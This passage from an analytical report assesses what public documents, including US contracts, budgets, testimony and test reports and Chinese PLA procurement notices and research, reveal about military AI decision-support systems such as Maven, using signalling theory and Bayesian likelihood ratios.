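| Tender | An office wants something that it probably lacks | Whether any supplier can provide it |
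| Budget request | Officials rank the system above other uses of the money | Whether the legislature will agree |
| Contract | A buyer and a supplier have agreed terms | How much the buyer will order, and whether the product works |
| User figures | Units have the system | Whether it improves their decisions |
| Independent test report | How the system performed in the test | How it will perform in a war |
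| Official inquiry | What happened in one case | How often it happens |

Tenders are easy to misread as proof of capability. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the Pentagon, plans to invite proposals in fiscal year 2027 that would speed its move to "autonomous, predictive, data-centric" intelligence, according to its notice for an industry day. The notice is evidence that the agency wants better autonomous intelligence tools, but it doesn't prove that the agency already has any.

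Doctrine has the same weakness as the IDF's rules on Lavender, since it shows what commanders required but not what their staff did.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Governments have reasons to mislead, so political scientists have long asked when to believe them. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has an agreed meaning, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is something that observers believe a government could not easily fake because it depends on what the government can actually do or intends to do.

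James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) explains how cost can make a signal credible. A leader can "tie hands" by making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon, or "sink costs" by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. A statement that is as easy to make when false as when true is weak evidence. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that weak actors have a reason to pretend to be strong, but only those who care a great deal about an issue will accept large losses to show it.

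CSET's 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions* applies this theory to AI and describes four kinds of cost. Governments tie their hands when they publicly commit themselves, for instance to testing their AI models. They sink costs when they build expensive test facilities. Installment costs fall due later, as when a government agrees to years of verification or to accounting for the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs, such as investment in AI models that are easier to interpret, are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them over time.

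Many military announcements about AI require little of the governments that make them. A promise constrains a government only if others can find out that it was broken and punish the government. In November 2026 the Pentagon changed the name of its Chief Digital and AI Office, which manages Maven, to the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America reports that the office also got a new logo and web domain. An office with no prospect of building superintelligence could have made the same changes, so the new name is almost no evidence of what this one can build.

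Spending is a better signal, but the theory assumes that the cost hurts the sender. A programme manager does not personally pay for a contract and may gain staff and influence from a bigger budget. A large contract therefore shows that the institution takes a system seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that the people who recommended the system had anything to lose if they were wrong.

### How far should a document change a belief?

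One definition of signalling, quoted in GreaterWrong's *Signaling*, is an action that is more likely or less costly if the information it conveys is true. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. It is the chance of seeing a document if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for updating a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

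Suppose the odds that an army will have a new planning tool in service within two years start even. The numbers in this example are all illustrative. Armies issue an enthusiastic press release for 60 per cent of the tools that arrive on time and 40 per cent of those that don't. The ratio is 1.5, so a press release raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent. A funded budget line with delivery milestones exists for 70 per cent of the tools that arrive on time and 10 per cent of those that don't. That ratio is 7, so a budget line raises even odds to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5 per cent.

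| Evidence (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One press claim | 1.5 | 60% |
| Ten independent press claims | 58 | 98% |
| Ten copies of one press claim | 1.5 | 60% |
| Funded line with delivery milestones | 7 | 87.5% |
| Funded line and an independent press claim | 10.5 | 91% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the documents are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the content of one document doesn't change how likely the other is to appear. Two documents from one office rarely meet that condition. The press officer has probably read the budget paper, and the same manager may have approved both. If the press release only repeats the budget paper, it adds no evidence, and the belief should stay at 87.5 per cent. Multiplying by the press release's ratio as well would be the same mistake as counting one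 photograph of a truck twice.

Different organisations can also repeat the same claim. In a 2025 speech, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that Maven's user base had more than quadrupled since March 2024 and that the latency of its models (the delay before they give a result) had improved by 80 per cent. *The Maven Program*, a page by Everforth ECS, one of the programme's contractors, quotes both figures, so the speech and the page together still provide only one official's word for them.

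The ratio also depends on the claim being tested. Suppose funded budget lines with milestones exist for 70 per cent of tools that eventually work well and 50 per cent of those that don't. The ratio is then only 1.4, and the budget line that gave an 87.5 per cent probability that the tool would be delivered gives a 58 per cent probability that it will work well.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers. A sceptic who starts at 10 per cent would end at 44 per cent after seeing the funded line, and no document can show whose starting point was better. Researchers could estimate some ratios by taking a hundred old budget lines and counting how many led to a delivered system. Even without such estimates, people who write down a ratio have to consider whether they would have seen the same document if the claim were false.

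### From $480 million to $1.3 billion

Palantir's May 2024 contract for the Maven Smart System had a five-year term and a ceiling of $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon can order, and this kind of contract obliges it to buy only a stated minimum. The increase shows that officials expected to need more than the first contract allowed, as they said at the time, but not that the Pentagon had spent $1.3 billion, or even $480 million. The Pentagon would have had little reason to nearly triple the ceiling if users had been leaving. Records of orders and payments would show how much it bought.

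It is also unclear how much of the ceiling is for the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop treats the increase as applying to that system. CSIS writes that the contract ceiling for Maven as a whole passed $1 billion in May 2025, and that work on the Maven Smart System was added to that contract only in the autumn. If CSIS is right, some of the money may be for other parts of Maven.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related platform for managing battles, but CSIS does not give a separate figure for either. Congress may also not fund the request. In 2022 the Pentagon planned to move parts of Project Maven to its AI office, but Congress passed a stopgap budget that did not fund the move. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, quotes the office's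 deputy chief as saying that this was the only thing holding up the whole transition.

### Two programs of record

A program of record is a US defence programme with its own formal requirement and continuing budget. Maven reportedly had this status in 2023, but in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. The two reports concern different parts of Maven.

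NGA Maven, the image-recognition programme, became a program of record in 2023. The Pentagon had split Project Maven the year before. NGA took the imagery work, including building the object-detection models, while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. The 2023 date comes from a Palantir press release quoted by DefenseScoop, and ExecutiveGov (2024) quotes Whitworth as saying that "NGA Maven is now a program of record". According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA Maven's detections feed into several other platforms.

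Feinberg's memo concerns the Maven Smart System, which displays those detections to users. The memo also moves the platform's administration from NGA to the AI office, so the earlier split cannot have been complete. When DefenseScoop asked how the new transition differed from the one in 2023, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security.

Someone who missed the distinction could wrongly conclude that the Pentagon announced the same thing twice, or that the platform has had stable funding since 2023.

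Maven's new status as a program of record is a fairly credible signal of intent because it brings a dedicated budget line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which would make the platform harder to abandon. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "as permanent a position as a program can get". Probasco, who studied Maven's early development, told DefenseScoop that the main purpose was to signal to the armed services that they should organise training and maintenance. She said there was no formalised training for Maven because it was not yet a program of record. That remark deserves some weight because she admires the platform. It also means that tens of thousands of people were using Maven before the services had set up standard training for it.

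It is unclear whether the Pentagon met its September deadline. Feinberg gave almost two dozen instructions but allowed the schedule to slip if a task would interfere with delivering the software, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). On 22 September, Harper still described the change as one that officials had orders to complete. The Marine Corps' wider licences took effect on 1 October, the first day of the new fiscal year, which is consistent with a completed transition but does not prove it. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have announced that the platform was formally a program of record.

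### Has the Pentagon fielded it?

The evidence that the platform is in service is much stronger. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command already used it. In October, Vincent reports, the Marine Corps told its commands to name someone to lead the platform's introduction and to find their counterparts in the units above and below. This order is useful evidence because the people receiving it would quickly notice if the software did not exist.

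CSIS reports Palantir's claim that the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that rate gives about 50,000 in January 2026 and 127,000 in September, close to the Pentagon's own figures of 50,000 and "over 100,000".

The match is less reassuring if the starting figure counts a different group of users. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Whitworth put the number of active NGA Maven users at 20,000, and that they reached it through more than 35 tools. CSIS gives the same number for the Maven Smart System. Some of the apparent growth since then may therefore come from comparing two different groups.

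Account totals can also overstate regular use. In 2024 Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week.

### The forecast for June 2026

In September 2025 Hirsh reported a forecast by NGA's director that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, using language models. The percentage could describe either a single report with no human author or everything that Maven sends, which makes the forecast harder to check.

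If one report was enough to meet the target, NGA had arguably met it a year early. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that Whitworth said in June 2025 that the agency was already circulating intelligence no person had touched, with a standard label to warn readers. In the passage reposted by Station HYPO, he used the same phrase, "100 percent machine-generated". The language model would then be the only new element in the forecast.

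The public evidence points against the reading of the forecast at the other extreme, that people would stop checking Maven's intelligence altogether. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Whitworth's successor, Bredenkamp, said NGA wanted to prepare every employee for "human machine teaming", and that the agency had still not released its AI framework. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026), from the same month, describes models that help analysts infer what is happening in an image and track changes.

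The most likely meaning is between the two, that a language model writes some reports that go to commanders without human editing. NGA does not appear to have announced whether this had begun by June 2026.

How much an agency's silence about a target matters depends on whether the agency would have announced a success. In an invented example, an open agency announces success 80 per cent of the time when it meets a target and 10 per cent of the time when it misses. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.2 to 0.9, or 0.22, which lowers the probability that the agency met its target from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. If a secretive agency's figures are 20 and 5 per cent, silence lowers that probability from 50 per cent to only 46 per cent.

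NGA was open about Maven in 2025, when its director spoke about it readily. It then changed directors, and by spring 2026, when asked about the handover of Maven, it referred questions to the Pentagon, which refused to answer. The forecast is therefore unconfirmed, and the silence is only modest evidence that the forecast failed. Even if it were confirmed, that would not show that the reports were accurate. To show that, NGA would have to publish how many of them contained errors and compare that with reports that analysts had edited.

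### Secrecy and exaggeration

Officials usually have more reason to release successes than failures, so secrecy can skew the public record. In March 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated the Maven Smart System in public, but over the following weeks the Pentagon and most of its commands would not answer DefenseScoop's questions about how the transition might affect the system. A former senior defence official called the demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what the platform does. In the same article, the official said that viewers wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

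Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew which vehicles Maven tends to miss could use more of them. But this does not explain every refusal. An overall error rate on old footage, for example, would probably help an enemy much less than it would help Congress. A former senior defence official also told DefenseScoop that a Pentagon so worried about security would not post daily videos of the targets it had hit.

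Budgets give officials another reason to exaggerate. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes part of the US military's optimism to rivalry between the services and to "strategic misrepresentation by program managers seeking resources". It also describes causes that don't involve deception, such as the military's can-do culture and the common tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, so a manager can believe an exaggerated forecast.

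Harper reports that in September Stanley described the result of using AI in Iran as "magic on the battlefield". At the same conference, his colleague James Mazol called the shortage of secure computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, and said that securing funds for "AI Arsenal", a plan for secure government data centres, was a prime legislative objective. Because the shortage was also an argument for the funding, Mazol's statement may deserve less trust than people often give an official who admits a weakness.

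Deterrence can encourage exaggeration too, since an enemy who overrates a weapon may decide not to fight. In 1994 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a US missile-defence project from the 1980s. The project planned to blow up a target if an interceptor passed near it, so that Soviet observers would think the interceptor had hit. The interceptors missed by too much for the project to use the trick, and it dropped the plan before its one successful test. But a government may also hide a real capability to keep an enemy from preparing for it, so an outsider cannot assume that every official claim is exaggerated by the same amount.

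### Who tests the software?

In a memo dated nine days after the Iran war began, Feinberg wrote that program-of-record status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". This is a promise about future testing. It suggests he thought Maven's testing could be more rigorous, but it does not show that earlier tests were poor.

NGA tests image-recognition models through an accreditation scheme with formal criteria and a standard information sheet for each model. MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* reports that one of the first two models to pass came from NGA's own Maven programme. That is better than no test, but the agency was judging its own work. The scheme has since opened to companies, which can submit models to a 90-day process. Passing may give them an advantage in winning contracts.

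Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an in-house reviewer passes 95 per cent of good models and 60 per cent of bad ones. A good model is then about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass raises a 50 per cent chance that the model is good to 61 per cent. If an independent tester passes 90 per cent of good models and 15 per cent of bad ones, a good model is 6 times as likely to pass, and a pass raises the same 50 per cent chance to 86 per cent. The certificate might look the same in both cases, so readers need to know how many models failed.

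Independent testing has become scarcer. In 1983 Congress created an office to oversee operational tests and report to Congress independently of the programmes being tested. Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half in May 2025, and his AI strategy the following January listed testing among the "blockers" to remove. Fewer testers will probably produce fewer critical reports even if the software gets no better, so a drop in published faults would be poor evidence of improvement.

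### Documents that outsiders can check

Defenders of official documents can reply that many of them are accurate, and for good reason. Congress can cut a programme whose managers mislead it, auditors can ask for the records, and competitors read contract announcements closely. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. Because of these checks, false statements cost more, which makes the documents better signals. (Chinese military documents, by contrast, face no independent legislature or courts.)

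The record supports much of this reply. DARPA openly reported Deep Green's delays in its budget papers, and the Pentagon accepted in a report to Congress that its strikes in Yemen had killed civilians. According to CSIS, the GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had not set and tracked concrete goals for CJADC2, its plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services. Feinberg has since called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of that plan. The GAO's finding is strong evidence because its auditors don't answer to the Pentagon, but it concerns how the whole plan was managed and doesn't measure Maven's accuracy.

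Such checks work best on things people can count, such as dollars, dates and licences. An auditor can compare an invoice with a payment, but to find out how often Maven mislabels a truck, they would need the images, the labels and somebody who knows what was there. The checks also depend on access, and outsiders still do not have access to the Pentagon's report on the Minab school.

A court case from June 2026 shows the value and limits of sworn testimony. The civil rights group NAACP had sued Elon Musk's company xAI under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines that power a data centre. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued that the suit threatened national security because it could cut off power for AI that supports military operations. Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that Stanley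 supported their argument by testifying under oath that Maven already used xAI's model, Grok.

The oath makes it very likely that Maven used Grok, which few public sources had reported. CSIS had written earlier that month that Anthropic's models had so far powered Maven's language functions. Both accounts could be right if Maven used several models, but neither shows which model helped with which strikes.

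The oath helps much less in judging how important Grok was. Stanley was supporting one side of a lawsuit, and a witness can exaggerate a tool's importance without stating a false fact. Opposing lawyers can often test such testimony by questioning the witness. Here, though, the government asked the judge to dismiss the whole suit, mainly arguing that the executive branch decides how to enforce the law. If the judge agreed, the case would end before anyone had to examine what Grok did.

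## What do Chinese documents show about AI in military command?

Chinese documents are good evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants AI at every level of command and is paying for many small projects to get it. They are very weak evidence that any of these systems works well or that commanders use them.

### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brings in advanced machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI and related technologies. In a 2017 speech, President Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the third stage. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that the PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentised war, and that the definitions remain deliberately vague. Foreign analysts therefore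 use their own definitions. Bresnick's covers defence uses of AI in general, while *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) defines intelligentisation as the use of AI-based weapons systems, which would leave out much planning software.

Chinese military writers, like American officials, want AI in command partly for speed. They expect it to shorten the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Speed also suits the PLA's theory of "system destruction warfare", which calls for paralysing an opponent by hitting its sensors, communications and command systems. AI would help find those weak points. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of China's Central Military Commission, has called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

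The PLA also wants decision support because it doubts its own officers, a reason that American officials rarely give. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) says that the PLA sees decision support as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens) mentions potential disloyalty as another motive. Inexperience may matter too, since China last fought a major war in 1979, but that also leaves the PLA with little combat data of its own to train software on.

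If the PLA is right to doubt its officers' judgement, human review will be a weak safeguard. Those same officers are supposed to notice when the software is wrong, and they may not dare to overrule a system their superiors installed because of that doubt.

### Who is writing, and for whom

Official texts are the most authoritative sources but the least detailed. Xi's speech, the 2019 defence white paper and the 14th Five-Year Plan commit the PLA to intelligentisation without specifying what the software should do.

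Academic articles are more specific, but their authors usually speak only for themselves. For example, Sun (2026) predicts in an automation journal article, *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military*, that AI will completely change war within a few years. Technical papers can also be old by the time they appear. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a language model for command and control, was submitted to the journal 17 months before it was published. In one of its sample exchanges, a user asks which steps lead to a commander's decision. The model gives standard staff college advice, which is to analyse the opponent, judge the situation and draw up a plan.

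Articles in the PLA's newspaper show what the military is willing to let its members read, but a signed commentary is not an order. Company publicity deserves the most suspicion because it is meant to sell products. Beijing Magicode, which sells combat simulations, advertises that several PLA branches use them for training and wargames.

Some systems are known mainly by name and purpose. Defense One describes "Aiwu LLM+", which a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University developed to plan tasks inside command systems, and "War Skull", a PLA wargaming system whose second version dates from 2020. It is uncertain how well War Skull's results would apply to real combat.

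### Nine thousand requests

Procurement notices are more useful because the PLA writes them to buy something. Researchers at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

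The requests cover all three levels of command.

| Level | What the PLA asked for |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic | Software that predicts social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data |
| Operational | Help for commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major events |
| Tactical | Software that recognises targets in satellite images and video, or matches intelligence from several sources to a target's location |

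The strategic requests are the most interesting because so little public evidence exists from any country about AI at that level. They suggest that part of the PLA wants software to interpret foreign governments' behaviour. Probasco and colleagues conclude that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals in a crisis, because software may be used to interpret them too.

These notices are strong evidence of what the PLA wanted. It published them to attract bidders, especially companies that had never worked for it, and a misleading description would have brought in the wrong bids. The notices also set out requirements, sometimes in detail. One specified a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

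None of this shows that anyone built the system. Probasco and colleagues think many of the projects were prototypes from which the PLA expected little, because most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away. They do not know which projects produced a working product or whether the PLA adopted any. They also chose not to count the requests by function, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The study therefore does not show what share of the 9,000 requests concerned decision support.

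### Who won the contracts

An award notice is better evidence than a request because it names a supplier and often a price. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two.

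State-owned defence companies won the largest contracts, worth $747,340 on average. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes radars and command systems, won 90, the most in this group. Companies that reported no state ownership won more contracts in total (764), but these averaged $170,048. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won the most in this second group, with 20, including one for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System". Northwestern Polytechnical University won about $167,000 to develop an "intelligent decision control system" that combines people and machines.

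The researchers define "AI-related" broadly, to include anything that "may involve" AI, as well as data collection and some hardware. Keywords that could qualify a project title include "data", "server" and "simulation". A language model also classified each notice, and a person settled the cases where the two methods gave different results. Even so, the 2,857 notices include many purchases, such as drones, that have little to do with command.

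The sums are also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The total is around 40 per cent of the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract. The PLA probably buys its main command systems through secret contracts, which the study could not include.

### The missing notices

Some award notices from January to April 2023 are missing from the data, so McFaul and colleagues compare only May to December of each year. The number of notices in those months rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent, not the 16 per cent they report. If all the notices from early 2023 were missing, comparing the two full years would have shown growth of 75 per cent.

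The 9,000 requests are no longer accessible online, and Probasco and colleagues do not explain why. They also leave out references to individual notices, partly because the documents are sensitive, so readers who want to check a quotation have to ask them.

CSET evidently had its copies before the requests disappeared, so that removal cannot have biased its sample, though earlier ones could have. Suppose the PLA publishes 1,000 AI-related notices in a year, 100 of them for command software, and officials take down 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900 before anyone copies them. Researchers would find 830 notices, and command software would account for 20 of them, or 2.4 per cent, instead of the true 10 per cent. If the PLA published the same number of each the following year and officials deleted none, researchers would find 100 notices for command software, and demand would seem to have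 grown fivefold although it had not changed.

This problem may be worse for anyone who starts collecting notices now, because officials know that foreigners read them. If fewer requests for command software appear in the future, the PLA may have lost interest, or it may only have become more careful about what it publishes.

### The "AI commander"

In 2024 Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that a laboratory at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang had built a "virtual commander". According to the article, it had "unprecedented supreme command authority" in large computer wargames and imitated the experience, personality and flaws of human commanders.

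The researchers' own abstract is much more modest. *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) probably describes the same project, since Chen also names Jia as the team's leader. According to the abstract, the PLA's simulations of joint operations have no software able to make a commander's decisions, so an officer has to play the part. To test a plan a thousand times, the officer would have to sit through a thousand simulated campaigns. Jia and colleagues designed a model of how a commander thinks and behaves so that the simulation could run without an officer in the role. They call it a "feasible solution" but give no test results in the abstract.

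Some design choices fit this purpose but would make little sense in a system meant to advise a real commander. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*, the researchers limited the software's memory so that it loses some knowledge when the memory is full. This limit makes a simulated general more realistic.

| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
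| Researchers designed a model of a commander | Their own abstract | Well supported |
| The model has taken part in wargames | Press reports of their paper | Plausible |
| It makes good decisions | A press report that it spotted new threats and devised plans, without figures | Hardly supported |
| The PLA will let it command real forces | None, and Chen reports that China forbids AI to lead its forces | Unsupported |

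The ban on AI command follows from the Communist Party principle that "the Party commands the gun". Only the party's Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. This gives China's leaders a strong political reason to deny machines formal authority, but the principle wouldn't stop a general from following a machine's advice.

The laboratory's work could still matter for decision support, because staff could use a virtual commander that behaved realistically to compare plans before a war, much as DARPA intended with Deep Green. Researchers could test its realism by giving it and a group of experienced officers the same situations and measuring how often it chose the same action as the officers.

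### What Chinese experts worry about

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles to developing or using it. Twenty of the 59 had authors from the PLA or its academies, and another 16 came from the defence industry.

Many of these authors thought that the PLA was behind the United States. They were concerned about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses data, about its sensors, and about its weak testing standards. Some feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese forces. These fears weaken the argument that the West must hurry because China has no such scruples.

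Criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, so the authors had little reason to invent faults. But they may have had reason to stress real ones, because a researcher who works on sensors benefits if the PLA thinks its sensors are poor. Bresnick also counts recommendations as evidence of weakness, but an author who calls for better data may only want to improve data that is already good. Almost all the articles predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese experts think of language models.

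One award in the contract data is a small independent sign that the PLA takes reliability seriously. It went to Beijing Jiaotong University for software to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which a system learns by trial and error. Such software could help users tell when a system's answer is little better than a guess. Nouwens warns that AI in PLA command would make escalation more likely if outsiders could not tell how it reached decisions or what data it used.

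Chinese officials have also warned publicly about over-reliance, but mainly when criticising the United States. In March 2026, a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, responded to a question about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran by objecting to letting AI "unduly influence" decisions about war. Tencent News published his statement as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. China Daily's English report, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), adds that he wanted all relevant weapon systems under human control. Because he was criticising another country's forces, his statement is weak evidence of how Chinese officers use software.

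### Maven as seen from Beijing

On 12 October 2026 the PLA's newspaper ran an article on Maven by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation"; 中国军网, China Military Online). Zhang and Li are full of praise for the system, and write that in Iran it rapidly screened more than 1,000 key targets, cut the kill chain to minutes and assessed the damage automatically.

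Zhang and Li credit their account of Maven in combat to "foreign media", which got much of its information from the Pentagon and Palantir. Their article is therefore not independent evidence that Maven works. An American reader could easily think it is, because a rival seems unlikely to praise a system that doesn't work. Zhang and Li even write that Maven takes limits on collateral damage into account when choosing a weapon, which the public American accounts do not establish.

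Zhang and Li then write that jamming, city buildings and camouflage make Maven less accurate, that its stores of secret data are a security risk, and that the volume of its output may overload commanders. They attribute these findings to tests and operations but do not identify any. The list of weaknesses may reveal more about the PLA than about Maven, because an opponent could use jamming and camouflage against Maven.

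They do not mention the school at Minab, although UN investigators had accused the United States of a war crime there less than a month earlier. Writers who mainly wanted to embarrass Washington would probably have started with it, so the omission suggests that they were more interested in learning from Maven. This fits CSET's earlier finding that the PLA regards the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for AI.

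American analysts use Chinese documents in a similar way. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA's short deadlines should spur the Pentagon to reform its purchasing, but they acknowledge that they have no information on how well the Chinese systems perform. Each military can therefore justify moving faster by citing the other's ambitions, without evidence that the other's software improves decisions.
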